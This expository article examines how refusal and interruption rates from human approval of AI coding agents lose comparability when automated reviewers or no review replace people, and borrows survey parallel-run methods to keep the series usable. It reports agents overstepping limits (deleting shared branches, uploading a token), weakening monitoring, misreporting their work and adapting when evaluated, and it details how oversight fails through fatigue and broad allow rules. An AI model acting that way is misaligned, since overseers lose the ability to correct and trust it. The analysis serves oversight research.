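# Keeping AI oversight signals comparable when human-in-the-loop monitoring is withdrawn

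## What information disappears when a person stops approving an AI system's actions?

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to do software work on a computer. It reads files, edits code, runs commands and contacts other machines, often taking many steps to complete a task that its user described in a sentence or two. Some of these steps can do damage that is hard to undo, so two prominent agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, have relied on permission prompts, which show the user each proposed action and wait for an answer before the agent runs it. Before Claude Code had any other reviewer, it asked by default about every file write and every shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

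A user who answers permission prompts is a human in the loop, a person who must approve an AI system's action or who stands ready to stop it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the idea to aviation, where the human is there to prevent unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human is there to authorise consequential acts, and to machine learning, where the human is there to supply data. Answers to permission prompts are also data that a developer can log and count, though people discussing the prompts tend to overlook this.

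Records of refusals, interruptions, overrides and takeovers are oversight signals. In a refusal, a person denies the agent's request for approval. An interruption halts the agent partway through its work, whether or not it had asked anything. An override reverses a decision made by the agent or another reviewer. In a takeover, the person does the job instead, as when a safety driver grabs the wheel of a self-driving car. Dividing the number of such events by a measure of exposure, such as actions reviewed, sessions run or miles driven, gives a rate that looks like a risk indicator.

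The record of human oversight is incomplete even while a person is still approving actions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) splits human oversight into monitoring and intervention. Logs mostly record intervention, so someone who studied a command for a minute before approving it leaves much the same entry as someone who pressed a key without looking.

### One command under three regimes

An oversight regime is the set of rules on who or what reviews an AI system's actions, which actions, and when. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident that illustrates how regimes differ. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a codebase, which can be stored locally on the user's machine or remotely on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to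 delete them. The user may have meant only the local copies.

Under manual approval, Claude Code stops before running a delete command and shows it to the user. If the user picks "No", Claude Code logs a decision event with the name of the tool, the decision "reject" and the source "user_reject" (or "user_abort" if the user dismissed the prompt without answering). No result event follows, because nothing ran. Anthropic documents this for organisations that export the logs. With default settings, the event omits the text of the command, so a later reader can tell that someone refused a shell command but not which one. No field records the reason either, so a user who saw the danger and a user who simply changed their mind produce identical entries.

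Approvals can record even less information. If the user picks "Yes, and don't ask again", an ordinary terminal session logs that choice once, and later commands that match the saved rule are logged with the source "config", a catch-all for decisions made without a prompt. One decision can then cover hundreds of actions that nobody looks at. Codex keeps similar records. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* lists the outcomes of approval requests as approved, approved with an amendment, approved for the session, denied or aborted, and also includes a count of undo actions.

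An automated reviewer is a model that approves or refuses actions in the person's place, as in Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic expects auto mode to block the same delete command, because the request was vague and the deletion is destructive and irreversible. The agent receives a reason and looks for another approach, while the user gets a notification and can find the command in a list of recent blocks.

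The log still records a refusal, but an analyst may struggle to tell who or what issued it. Anthropic's documented source values include none for the automated reviewer. The closest is "config", which covers the active permission mode, allow rules, deny rules and company policy, and the event does not record which of these applied. A separate event for each mode switch helps, but a session that starts in auto mode and stays there has no switch to log. OpenAI addressed the same ambiguity in Codex on 19 March 2026, when a change recorded in *codex-otel* (2026) gave the automated reviewer's decisions a separate label from "user" and "config".

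No label can restore the answer the user would have given. When the automated reviewer lets a dangerous action through, the log shows an ordinary approval and then an ordinary result. People still judge some actions, but mainly when they decide to allow a blocked command or when approval prompts resume, which Anthropic says happens after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. These judgments therefore come mostly from cases where the reviewer blocked something, and almost none concern dangerous actions it missed, unless a user happens to be watching and interrupts.

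With no review, the deletion goes ahead. Claude Code's bypassPermissions mode keeps a few safeguards, including explicit deny rules and a check on commands that would erase something like the home directory, but an ordinary deletion of remote branches triggers neither. The equivalent in Codex is to set approvals to "never", and OpenAI's *Auto-review* says that "there is nothing to review" in that case.

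When a person stops approving an AI system's actions, the record loses any judgement that a command was wrong. Claude Code can still log a completed command, with its duration and whether it succeeded. OpenAI (2026) makes a related point about conventional security logs, which mostly record what happened, such as a process starting or a file changing, and leave defenders to work out why. Reading the finished code carefully may not help either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) observes that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces, as when a branch disappears from a shared server. A refusal count of zero under these conditions reflects the lack of human approval, not the quality of the actions.

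### Why a developer wants the series to continue

The most obvious use of refusal rates is to compare models. A developer about to ship a new model wants to know whether it attempts more dangerous things than its predecessor. Comparing this quarter's refusal rate with last quarter's provides easily obtained evidence, as long as both rates measure the same thing.

Human approval data also supports the case for autonomy itself. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defended the new default largely by comparing auto mode with manual review, which requires a human baseline. Once most users have stopped answering approval prompts, anyone repeating the comparison must either reuse figures gathered on older models or pay people to produce new ones.

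Deterioration can also become harder to detect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists possible responses to degraded performance, including recalibration, narrower deployment and more human review, but all of these require someone to notice the problem first. According to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI tracks escalation rates, approval and rejection rates, and user overrides in production, among other figures. However, user overrides of an automated reviewer have no baseline from the manual period, because the user was the reviewer then.

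Refusals also provide test cases for the automated systems that replace human approval. To test its automated reviewer on real misbehaviour, Anthropic assembled 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Anthropic reports that auto mode has since become the default for Claude Code inside the company. Employees therefore have fewer chances to deny actions, which cuts off much of the supply of new test cases.

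### A refusal count that falls while the AI stays the same

A series break is a point in a time series after which the figures are produced differently, so earlier and later values are not directly comparable. The cause can be as mundane as a software update. Until version 2.1.216, Claude Code logged certain technical failures of the permission prompt, and some interruptions in sessions run by other software, as "user_reject". Later versions log those failures as "config" and those interruptions as "user_abort". An organisation that charted user rejections across the upgrade could see a drop even though neither its users nor the model had changed.

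Replacing the reviewer has the same effect on a larger scale. Suppose a hypothetical agent attempts 1,000 actions a month, 20 of them truly dangerous, and its behavior never changes. In June a person reviews every action, in July an automated reviewer does, and in August nobody does.

| | June: person | July: automated reviewer | August: no review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions attempted | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
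| Dangerous actions among them | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Dangerous actions refused | 5 | 16 | 0 |
| Harmless actions refused | 25 | 6 | 0 |
| **Refusals in the log** | **30** | **22** | **0** |
| Dangerous actions carried out | 15 | 4 | 20 |

The agent was equally dangerous throughout, and August was the worst month for the people affected by its actions. Yet someone who saw only the row of refusals would conclude that the agent improved by about a quarter in July and became perfectly safe in August. The fall of 8 refusals from June to July is entirely discontinuity, which is the part of a change at a series break caused by the new method rather than by a change in the world.

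The arithmetic behind the table is short. Let N be the number of actions reviewed and p the share of them that are dangerous. Let s be the reviewer's sensitivity, the share of dangerous actions it stops, and f its false alarm rate, the share of harmless actions it stops. The expected number of refusals R is then

R = N × [p × s + (1 − p) × f]

The person in June has a sensitivity of 25% and a false alarm rate of about 2.6%; the automated reviewer has 80% and about 0.6%. A developer can usually get N and R from the logs. The other three quantities are unknown in ordinary operation, and one equation is not enough to solve for them.

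The comparison can also hide a real change. Suppose that in July the developer also ships a worse model, one that attempts 30 dangerous actions instead of 20. The automated reviewer stops 24 of them and about 6 harmless ones, for a total of 30 refusals, the same as in June. The chart stays flat even though the agent attempts 50% more dangerous actions. The old method would barely have shown the change either, since the same person reviewing the worse model would have logged about 32 refusals.

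### Three things that can change at once

The values in the equation can change for three separate reasons. The AI's behaviour may change, which affects p. The set of actions under review may change, which affects N and usually p, because the actions dropped from review tend to be less risky than those kept. The reviewer may also change, which affects s and f.

Codex's Auto-review changes little besides the reviewer. OpenAI describes it as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The agent works inside a sandbox that limits which files and networks it can reach, and it must ask before going beyond those limits. Those requests used to wait for a person and now go to a second agent, but the sandbox's limits haven't changed. Sessions still diverge from human-reviewed ones after the first denial, because Codex tells the agent to find a materially safer way or stop and ask the user, and it ends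 the turn after repeated denials. Later requests in a session therefore depend partly on the new reviewer's decisions.

Claude Code's auto mode changes all three, by Anthropic's own description. Edits to ordinary files in the working directory now go through unreviewed. But Claude Code also suspends broad rules, such as one that lets any Python command run, so some commands that used to run without the user's approval now go to the automated reviewer. The mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. Asking "Local branches or remote ones?" would have prevented the deletion without producing a refusal to log.

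Products also differ in which actions they ask a person to review. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that Claude Code prompts on every action by default, while Codex prompts at the sandbox boundary. Refusal rates from the two products would not be comparable even if the same person had answered both sets of prompts.

Approval logs sometimes don't show that an AI agent has replaced a human reviewer. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examined a fintech startup that required someone other than the author to approve each change before it was merged into the main codebase. According to the summary in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026), 263 changes were merged under that rule, and for 71 of them the only approval was one an AI agent had submitted through the tech lead's account. Counting approvals by account name would have shown human approval for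 all 263.

The three sources can also affect one another. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that monitoring may alter the behaviour it measures, since an agent that knows it is being evaluated may adapt. An agent might therefore behave differently under an automated reviewer than under a person, which would change s and f, and so change p.

Coding agents went through this change during 2026. OpenAI released Auto-review in April. Anthropic first offered auto mode as an option, then made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. Its documentation now lists auto mode as the built-in default on every plan for sessions in a terminal or in the VS Code editor. Users who had chosen another default could keep it. The people still answering permission prompts are therefore increasingly those who chose to, and their refusals are a poor guide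 to what other users would refuse.

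## What did human interventions measure in the first place?

People refuse an agent's action because it looks dangerous, but also because it is slow, unnecessary or not what they had in mind. A refusal rate adds all these cases together. Dividing the earlier equation by the number of actions reviewed turns the count of refusals into a rate, and from here on R stands for that rate:

R = p·s + (1 − p)·f

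Suppose 2% of actions are dangerous (p), and a reviewer stops 60% of those (the sensitivity, s) and 2% of the harmless ones (the false alarm rate, f). The refusal rate R is then 1.2% plus 1.96%, or about 3.2%. The reviewer is thirty times as likely to stop a dangerous action as a harmless one, yet most refusals are of harmless actions because there are so many more of them.

"False alarm" is a slightly misleading name for f, because f also includes safe commands that users refuse for other reasons, such as wanting a different library. A model that gets better at guessing what its user wants will therefore lower both f and R without attempting fewer dangerous actions.

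R can even fall while p rises. Suppose that a few months later the same person is working with an agent that attempts twice as many dangerous actions, 4% instead of 2%. The person has also become less attentive and refuses only 20% of dangerous actions and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 actions, they refuse 8 of the 40 dangerous ones and about 10 of the 960 harmless ones, so R drops from 3.2% to 1.8%, even though the number of dangerous actions that get through rises from 8 to 32.

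Rearranging the formula as R = f + p·(s − f) shows that R responds weakly to danger when the reviewer is poor, because each extra percentage point of p moves R by only s − f percentage points. In an Anthropic experiment, paid testers stopped 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. With that sensitivity and an assumed false alarm rate of 3%, doubling p from 1% to 2% would raise R by about a tenth of a percentage point, which would be hard to notice in a product whose users and tasks change every month.

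### What experienced users do differently

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes human supervision before the automated reviewer became the default. The study drew on millions of interactions in Claude Code and through the company's public API, which other firms use to build agents. It measures interruptions per turn, which runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

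People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with full auto-approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. The Decoder, a news site, took this to mean that experienced users don't intervene much more often. That is a fair reading of an increase of about four percentage points, but the relative increase is about 80%.

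Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users check each action before it runs, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

That may be right, but several other things could produce the same curves. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the rise in auto-approval may be people finding the setting they preferred all along. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more human input. Anthropic mentions both possibilities. There is also a selection problem. The charts cover accounts created after 19 September 2025 and the study came out on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These are unusually heavy users, and more cautious people may have stopped using Claude Code long before reaching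 that many sessions.

The denominator matters at least as much. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that one prompt from a novice sets off about 5 actions and one from an expert about 12. If new and experienced users differed by the same amount, new users' 5 interruptions per 100 turns would be 1 per 100 actions, and experienced users' 9 per 100 turns would be 0.75 per 100 actions, so the rate would fall with experience instead of rising. The comparison is only illustrative, because the study rated expertise in the task at hand and not time spent with the product, but it shows that a per-turn rate can't substitute for a per-action rate.

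Survey evidence also counts against the idea that people who delegate more compensate with closer review or other safeguards. Among the 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, those who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. The survey relies on self-reports and didn't measure interruptions against autonomy as Anthropic did. Still, if compensation were common, the survey would probably show some sign of it.

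Inside Anthropic, human interventions fell instead, from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic used Claude to judge how difficult each session was and whether it succeeded. The obvious explanation is that a more capable agent needs less correcting, which in the formula is mostly a fall in f. The agent may also have attempted fewer dangerous things, or the employees may have watched less closely. The higher success rate doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because an agent can finish its task and still do something reckless along the way. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub authentication token to an internal compute cluster.

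### Most interventions are about the work

Anthropic also had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In the largest group, 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. In 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone, in another 7% they wanted to do the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their minds about the requirements. None of these categories is about danger. But about a third of interruptions fall outside the published categories, and a "correction" could well be someone stopping a bad deletion, so the share that concerns danger is unknown, though it is unlikely to be a majority.

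Danger features more prominently when developers are asked directly why they intervene. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 34% of respondents named a risky or destructive command as a reason, and 35% named changes to files the agent should not touch. More respondents named a misunderstood task (65%), a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changes beyond what they asked for (51%). These percentages count respondents who named each reason, not interventions, so danger could still account for only a small fraction of logged interventions.

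Counting only interruptions also misses most objections, about nine in ten in one dataset. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to public logging. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and objected after it had finished in 45.7%, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure.

These data also disagree with Anthropic's study, in which Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. In Baumann and colleagues' Claude Code sessions, questions appeared in about 3% of turns and interruptions in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Their volunteers were early adopters and may not work like other users. The frequency of questions matters because a question can take the place of a refusal. By Anthropic's count, 11% of Claude's own stops were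 to get approval or confirmation before it acted. A model that asks for approval more often will produce fewer refusals and interruptions, even if its initial plans are just as risky.

A drop in overall pushback can hide a change in what people object to. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find 16,118 episodes of visible pushback in 20,574 real sessions, some of them from *SWE-chat*. About 90.5% of the episodes required extra effort from the user or reduced their trust, but did no irreversible damage. The overall rate of episodes declined over time, but violations of the user's explicit constraints and false reports by the agent about its own work each made up a growing share.

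Violations made up a growing share of a shrinking total, which doesn't prove that they became more common but does make the total a poor summary. The severity figure is also rough, because the model's severity labels matched the experts' on only 64% of a test sample. Tang and colleagues could count only failures that someone noticed and complained about in the chat, so they missed problems that users never saw or fixed without comment.

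### Exposure was shrinking before the default changed

The figures Anthropic published to justify making auto mode the default on 14 August 2026 suggest that the series break had already been under way for months, as users changed what they reviewed one setting at a time. That date may therefore not mark a clean break.

Users rejected 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval before starting work. Plans and prompts give people different amounts of information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* ranks plans among the most informative things an agent can show for approval and a raw single-line command among the least. Users can also reject a plan over taste or approach, so the higher rejection rate doesn't mean that they are thirteen times as alert to danger when they read one.

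Rejecting a plan also changes exposure. A user who turns down a plan to migrate a production database never sees the permission prompts it would have led to. The dangerous commands never enter the prompt record, and p falls among the remaining prompts because the user intervened earlier, when reviewing the plan.

Approval by habit has a less visible effect because it reduces the number of prompts that people judge without changing the number they are shown. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 practitioners about how they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% that they skim, and 21% that they approve by default, with some overlap. If people read only half of their prompts, a refusal rate of 3% per prompt shown is 6% per prompt read.

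Actions covered by an allow-rule run without a permission prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written such a rule for at least some shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python script can do almost anything. If both figures are shares of all active users, as they appear to be, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. The share of users with a rule was growing by about a percentage point a week, so at that rate it would differ by about 13 points between one quarter and the next, which would affect any comparison of the two.

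The effect on R depends on what the rule covers. The attentive person described earlier stops 60% of dangerous actions and 2% of harmless ones. Suppose 400 of their 1,000 commands run through Python, including 12 of the 20 dangerous ones. If they allow all Python commands, they review only the other 600, which include 8 dangerous ones. R falls from 3.2% to 2.8%, while the number of dangerous actions carried out rises from 8 to about 15. A narrow rule that exempts 400 harmless test runs instead raises R to 3.9%, although the number of dangerous actions carried out stays at 8. The person's judgement and the agent are the same in all these cases.

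A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions mode, which skips prompts, so they contribute no refusals. If those sessions would otherwise have produced as many refusals as the others, the refusal rate per session is about a quarter lower than it would be if everybody answered prompts. A rate per prompt avoids this drop, but it describes only the people who still see prompts. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That figure is a poor guide to how many were doing so at any given time.

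Anthropic found that the work under review also changed between October 2025 and April 2026. Sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of the total, while sessions spent operating software, including deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%. A mistake in a live deployment can hurt more people than a mistake in a local bug fix. On the public API, Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex. It treats these figures as upper bounds because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

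### A safe agent or an inattentive reviewer?

Anthropic's earlier post on how it built auto mode reported that users accepted 93% of prompts. By August the figure was 97%, so the refusal rate had fallen from 7% to 3%. Neither post gives the period or the number of prompts behind its figure, so the size of the fall is uncertain. If the figures are accurate, Claude may have become safer or better at its job, or users may have stopped looking at the prompts.

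After enough prompts, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is usually called approval fatigue. In the formula, it lowers s and probably f too, since someone who approves everything refuses neither dangerous nor harmless actions. The idea comes from older research on security warnings and privacy notices. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) describes the same risk for commercial agents that rely on users to approve actions, where people may start to ignore warnings or grant more than they should.

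Both readings of a 3% refusal rate fit the formula, with very different consequences. The values in this table are invented:

| | Safe agent, attentive reviewer | Risky agent, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous share of actions, p | 0.1% | 5% |
| Sensitivity, s | 90% | 15% |
| False alarm rate, f | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| **Refusal rate, R** | **3.0%** | **3.0%** |
| Dangerous actions approved per 1,000 | 0.1 | 42.5 |

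The reassuring reading of a low refusal rate has some support. Most prompts probably concern routine commands, and Anthropic's classifier flagged only 0.8% of actions on the public API as irreversible. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or raise privileges more carefully than others. Someone who approves a hundred file listings and stops a deletion would have a very low refusal rate and still be a good reviewer.

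The evidence on how people actually handle prompts is less encouraging. A third of the same respondents admitted that they had become less careful over time. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents involving agents were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70% against 43%). This may be partly because heavy users hear about more incidents, although the difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. Participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) supervised a simulated day of agent actions, and a human explicitly approved most of the overreaching ones, according to Salerno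 and colleagues' summary.

Low sensitivity can result from uninformative prompts as well as inattention, because even a careful reader can judge only what the prompt shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine even to a careful user, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

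The direct way to tell the table's attentive reviewer from its inattentive one is a seeded test, in which a harmless prompt displays a dangerous command and the developer records whether the user refuses it. The attentive reviewer would refuse nine in ten of these commands, and the inattentive one about one in seven. Anthropic's paid testers were much closer to the inattentive reviewer, and they did worse the more prompts they had already answered.

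However, a seeded test measures s but not p. An inattentive person may be supervising a safe agent, in which case the inattention does no harm until the agent changes. Estimating p requires a judge that doesn't rely on the user's objections. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research lab Transluce had a language model read *SWE-chat* transcripts and found severe cases of agents weakening monitoring or review in 1.9% of sessions, and of agents overselling their results in 1.8%.

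Ordinary logs could offer weaker clues about whether reviewers were paying attention, but only if they keep the text of each command, which Claude Code's exported events omit by default. An attentive reviewer should refuse deletions far more often than file listings. A reviewer who refuses both at the same rate isn't discriminating between them. A tired reviewer's refusal rate should fall over a long session even when the commands are of the same kind. Neither pattern is conclusive, since an agent may ask for different things late in a session, but both are easy to look for.

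### What the old series can serve as a benchmark for

The historical record is good evidence about the burden of supervision because it shows how often people had to answer, correct or stop an agent. Developers can compare a new arrangement directly against this record to see whether it interrupts users less, provided the units match.

The baseline can also describe manual approval as people actually practised it, including the skimming, the broad rules and the bypassed sessions. That is a legitimate but low standard for an automated reviewer to beat. Anthropic conceded that for someone who approves every action carefully, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression". Records of ordinary users clicking through prompts can't provide a benchmark for that kind of careful review.

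As a measure of how dangerous the agent was, the series is close to useless without outside information. Solving the formula for p gives

p = (R − f) / (s − f)

With R at 3% and s at the testers' 13.6%, p is zero if every refusal was a false alarm (f = 3%) and 22% if none was (f = 0). The true value is surely nearer the bottom of that range, but the refusal rate alone can't show that. Trends in the refusal rate have the same problem, because s and f changed along with users' habits, the rules they wrote and the model's understanding of what they wanted. A developer could still learn something about p from a period in which it had measured s and f separately, on the same kinds of action and with the same kinds of user. The published figures include no such measurement for most of the manual period.

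## How do statistical agencies change a method without losing the trend?

Statistical agencies have long faced this problem. A published unemployment rate depends partly on whom the agency interviews, how it reaches them and how it words the questions. Agencies sometimes have to change these methods because the wording has dated or the budget has shrunk. Readers then need to know whether a shift in the rate reflects a change in unemployment or only the change in method. The preferred solution is to run the old and new methods side by side for a while and measure the gap between their results.

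### A true value plus a bias

The reasoning rests on a simple model, which van den Brakel, Smith and Compton (2008), in *Quality procedures for survey transitions*, apply to surveys. Each recorded answer is the person's true value, plus a bias that comes with the method, plus a random error. In a large sample the random errors roughly cancel, which leaves

y = u + b

where y is the survey's figure, u is the true value and b is the bias of the method. If both methods measure the same population at the same time, the discontinuity is

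(u + b_new) − (u + b_old) = b_new − b_old

The true value u cancels out, so an agency can measure a discontinuity precisely without learning u or either bias. Interviewing the whole population would not help, because every interview would have the same bias b.

A method's bias does little harm to a trend as long as the method stays the same, because two figures that are both three points too high still differ by the right amount. When the method changes, the bias can change too, and the trend then includes that shift along with any real change.

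In the invented example from the first section, 20 of every 1,000 actions were dangerous, the person refused 30 and the automated reviewer refused 22. If the true value is 20, the person's bias was +10 and the automated reviewer's was +2. A parallel run would show only the difference between them, −8, and not that the automated reviewer's count was closer to the truth.

The Netherlands provides a real example. Two government ministries there oversaw a telephone survey that measured, among other things, how many people were satisfied with the police after their last contact with them. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistical office, conducted the intended replacement, and the two surveys ran side by side in 2005 and again in 2006:

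| Satisfied with the police | Old survey | New survey | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 61.75% | 52.38% | −9.37 points |
| 2006 | 63.40% | 55.14% | −8.26 points |

Satisfaction rose a little under both methods, though neither rise is statistically clear on its own. Someone with only the old survey for 2005 and the new one for 2006 would have reported a fall of 6.6 points.

Part of the gap was a selection effect: the two surveys reached different people. The old survey covered only people with a listed telephone line, so it under-represented young people and ethnic minorities, who tended to think less of the police. The interview method may also have affected the answers (a mode effect), since the new survey interviewed people without a listed line face to face.

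The timing of interviews can also matter, because interviews in the first three months of a year cover a different stretch of people's lives from interviews spread over all twelve. The context of a question affects the answers too. In an American experiment that van den Brakel and colleagues describe, people reported more crimes against them when questions about neighbourhood safety and the police came first. The earlier questions may have helped them remember crimes, or led them to count crimes that had happened too long ago.

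Human oversight of coding agents can undergo closely similar changes. A rule that exempts all Python commands from review changes the selection of commands, and replacing the human reviewer with a model changes the mode of review. Someone who judges a deletion the next day knows things that nobody knew when the approval prompt appeared. Reading the agent's plan first also changes the context in which a reviewer sees a command.

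### From pilot to switch

An agency that changes only how it processes survey answers needs no new fieldwork. It can run the old answers through the new procedure and compare the results. New questions or a new way of reaching people require new data, and these transitions usually begin with a small pilot.

The pilot is the time to find confusing questions and broken software, because the new method has to be final before the agency starts measuring the discontinuity. Van den Brakel, Zhang and Tam (2017) point out in *Measuring discontinuities due to survey process redesigns* that any improvement made during the measurement immediately makes it out of date. This rule would be awkward for an AI developer that retrains its automated reviewer every few weeks, because it may never have a final version to measure.

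The next step is an embedded experiment, in which the agency draws its usual sample and randomly assigns part of it to the new method. The regular survey serves as the control group, so half of the experiment is already paid for. Random assignment matters for interviewers too, because if the experienced ones all stay with the old method, the agency can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of experience. If each interviewer uses only one method, the 2017 paper also suggests considering a double-blind design, since people who know they are in an experiment may behave differently.

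A parallel run that is too small can miss a discontinuity that readers will later notice, so the agency first decides how large a difference the run must be able to detect. A run large enough to do this can be expensive. For a planned redesign of Australia's labour force survey, statisticians wanted an 80% chance of detecting a 2.5% difference in the number of unemployed people. They would have needed to run both versions at full size for 18 months.

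An agency can switch methods gradually. In 1998 Statistics Netherlands began the year with 13,000 addresses a month on the old version of its travel survey and 1,650 on the new one, then reversed the proportions over the last two quarters. By the end of the year it had measured the discontinuity and knew that its field staff could cope. Response rates rose from about 55% to more than 70%. Australia also moved its labour force interviews from paper to computer in stages, starting with a random 10% of interviewers in October 2003 and increasing the share to 40% in February 2004, 70% in June and 100% in August.

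Overlap also lets an agency fall back on the old method. When the Dutch police figures came out more than nine points lower under the new survey, the ministry that used them to evaluate the police kept the old survey going for another year, which was possible only because it had not yet ended. Once the agency has measured the gap, it can convert one series to the level of the other, or leave both unchanged and mark the break.

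### One number for the whole package

A redesign usually changes several things at once, and agencies mostly don't try to measure how much each change affected the results. Fully separating the effects of five changes would take an experiment with 32 versions of the survey, one for every combination of old and new. With equal groups, only one person in sixteen would get either the completely old version or the completely new one, the two that the agency needs to compare. Interviewers would also have to avoid mixing up the versions.

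Agencies measure the combined effect of all the changes. This is enough to repair the series, but it doesn't explain the gap, and the result applies only to that combination of changes. If an agency later reverses one change, it can't subtract that change's share of the effect.

For a coding agent, the package should contain only changes to oversight. The series is supposed to track u, which includes the model's behaviour, so both reviewers need to judge the same model.

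### A test that produced its own effect

The United States redesigned its Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official unemployment rate, in January 1994. Interviewers switched from paper to computers and began using an extensively reworded questionnaire. To prepare, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) and the Census Bureau ran a parallel survey with the new method from July 1992 to December 1993. It covered about 12,000 households a month, compared with 60,000 in the official survey.

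In 1993 the parallel survey gave an unemployment rate of 7.3%, against 6.8% in the official survey, a difference of 0.5 points with a margin of error of 0.2. In *Revisions in the Current Population Survey Effective January 1994*, Cohany, Polivka and Rothgeb cautioned that they could not fully separate the causes, but they offered plausible explanations. The gap was larger for women, possibly because interviewers using the old questionnaire had opened by asking people who looked like homemakers whether they had spent most of the week "keeping house or something else". The new questions were also better at picking up casual work and the search for it.

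In January 1994, when the official survey adopted the new method, the agencies switched the parallel survey to the old method and continued it until May. If the new method raised measured unemployment by half a point, the parallel survey should then have shown the lower rate, but it still showed the higher one.

Polivka and Miller (1994), in *The CPS After the Redesign*, concluded that something about the parallel survey itself was raising the figure. If that effect is e and the effect of the new method is m, the parallel survey differed from the official one by e + m before January and by e − m after the swap. Averaging the two gaps gives e, and half the difference between them gives m. Using 20 months of data, they estimated e at 0.41 points and m at 0.079 points (standard error 0.076). The new method's estimated effect on the overall rate had fallen from half a point to a value indistinguishable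 from zero.

Supervisors suggested workload as a reason. Interviewers on the official survey had more households to cover, so they had less time to pursue people who didn't respond at first, while the parallel survey's supervisors had more time to deal with problems. The parallel survey also had a different sample design and its own staff. Because it wasn't a random split of the official survey, the comparison picked up differences unrelated to the questionnaire.

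The weak point of the revised estimate is its assumption that each method had the same effect before and after the swap. Most of the parallel survey's households had already answered the new questionnaire by January 1994, which might have influenced how they answered the old one. If that influence was wearing off, the gap should have shrunk over the following months, but it didn't. Other researchers estimated the change from payroll data and unemployment insurance claims, without using the parallel survey, and got about 0.08 points, which agrees with the revised estimate and makes it fairly convincing.

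Some effects remained. The new method raised the share of women recorded as employed by 0.84 percentage points, equivalent to roughly 750,000 women by the multiplicative estimate. The same rewording had also seemed to explain higher unemployment among women, but that effect mostly disappeared, so a plausible explanation for why a method would change the figures is weak evidence that it did.

An AI developer could easily repeat the mistake. If it paid a panel to stand in for ordinary users and approve actions, the panelists might read prompts more carefully because they were paid. The difference between the panel's results and the automated reviewer's would then include the effect of that extra care. The developer could detect this effect by swapping the methods between groups, as the American agencies did.

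### Coding the same records twice

A new classification is easier to handle, because an agency can apply both versions to the same records. In 2008, European agencies began moving to a new classification of businesses by economic activity. Most countries kept a register with both codes for one or two years, according to van den Brakel and colleagues, and Australia did much the same for its own industry codes. Because the businesses are identical, every difference between the two sets of totals comes from the coding.

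Health statisticians use this approach when the international classification of causes of death changes. They code the same death certificates under both versions, then divide the number of deaths assigned to a cause under the new version by the number under the old. The result is called a comparability ratio. If coders assign 1,000 deaths to pneumonia under the old version and 800 under the new one, the ratio is 0.8. A 20% drop in recorded pneumonia deaths in the first year of the new version would then reflect the change in coding, with no change in actual mortality.

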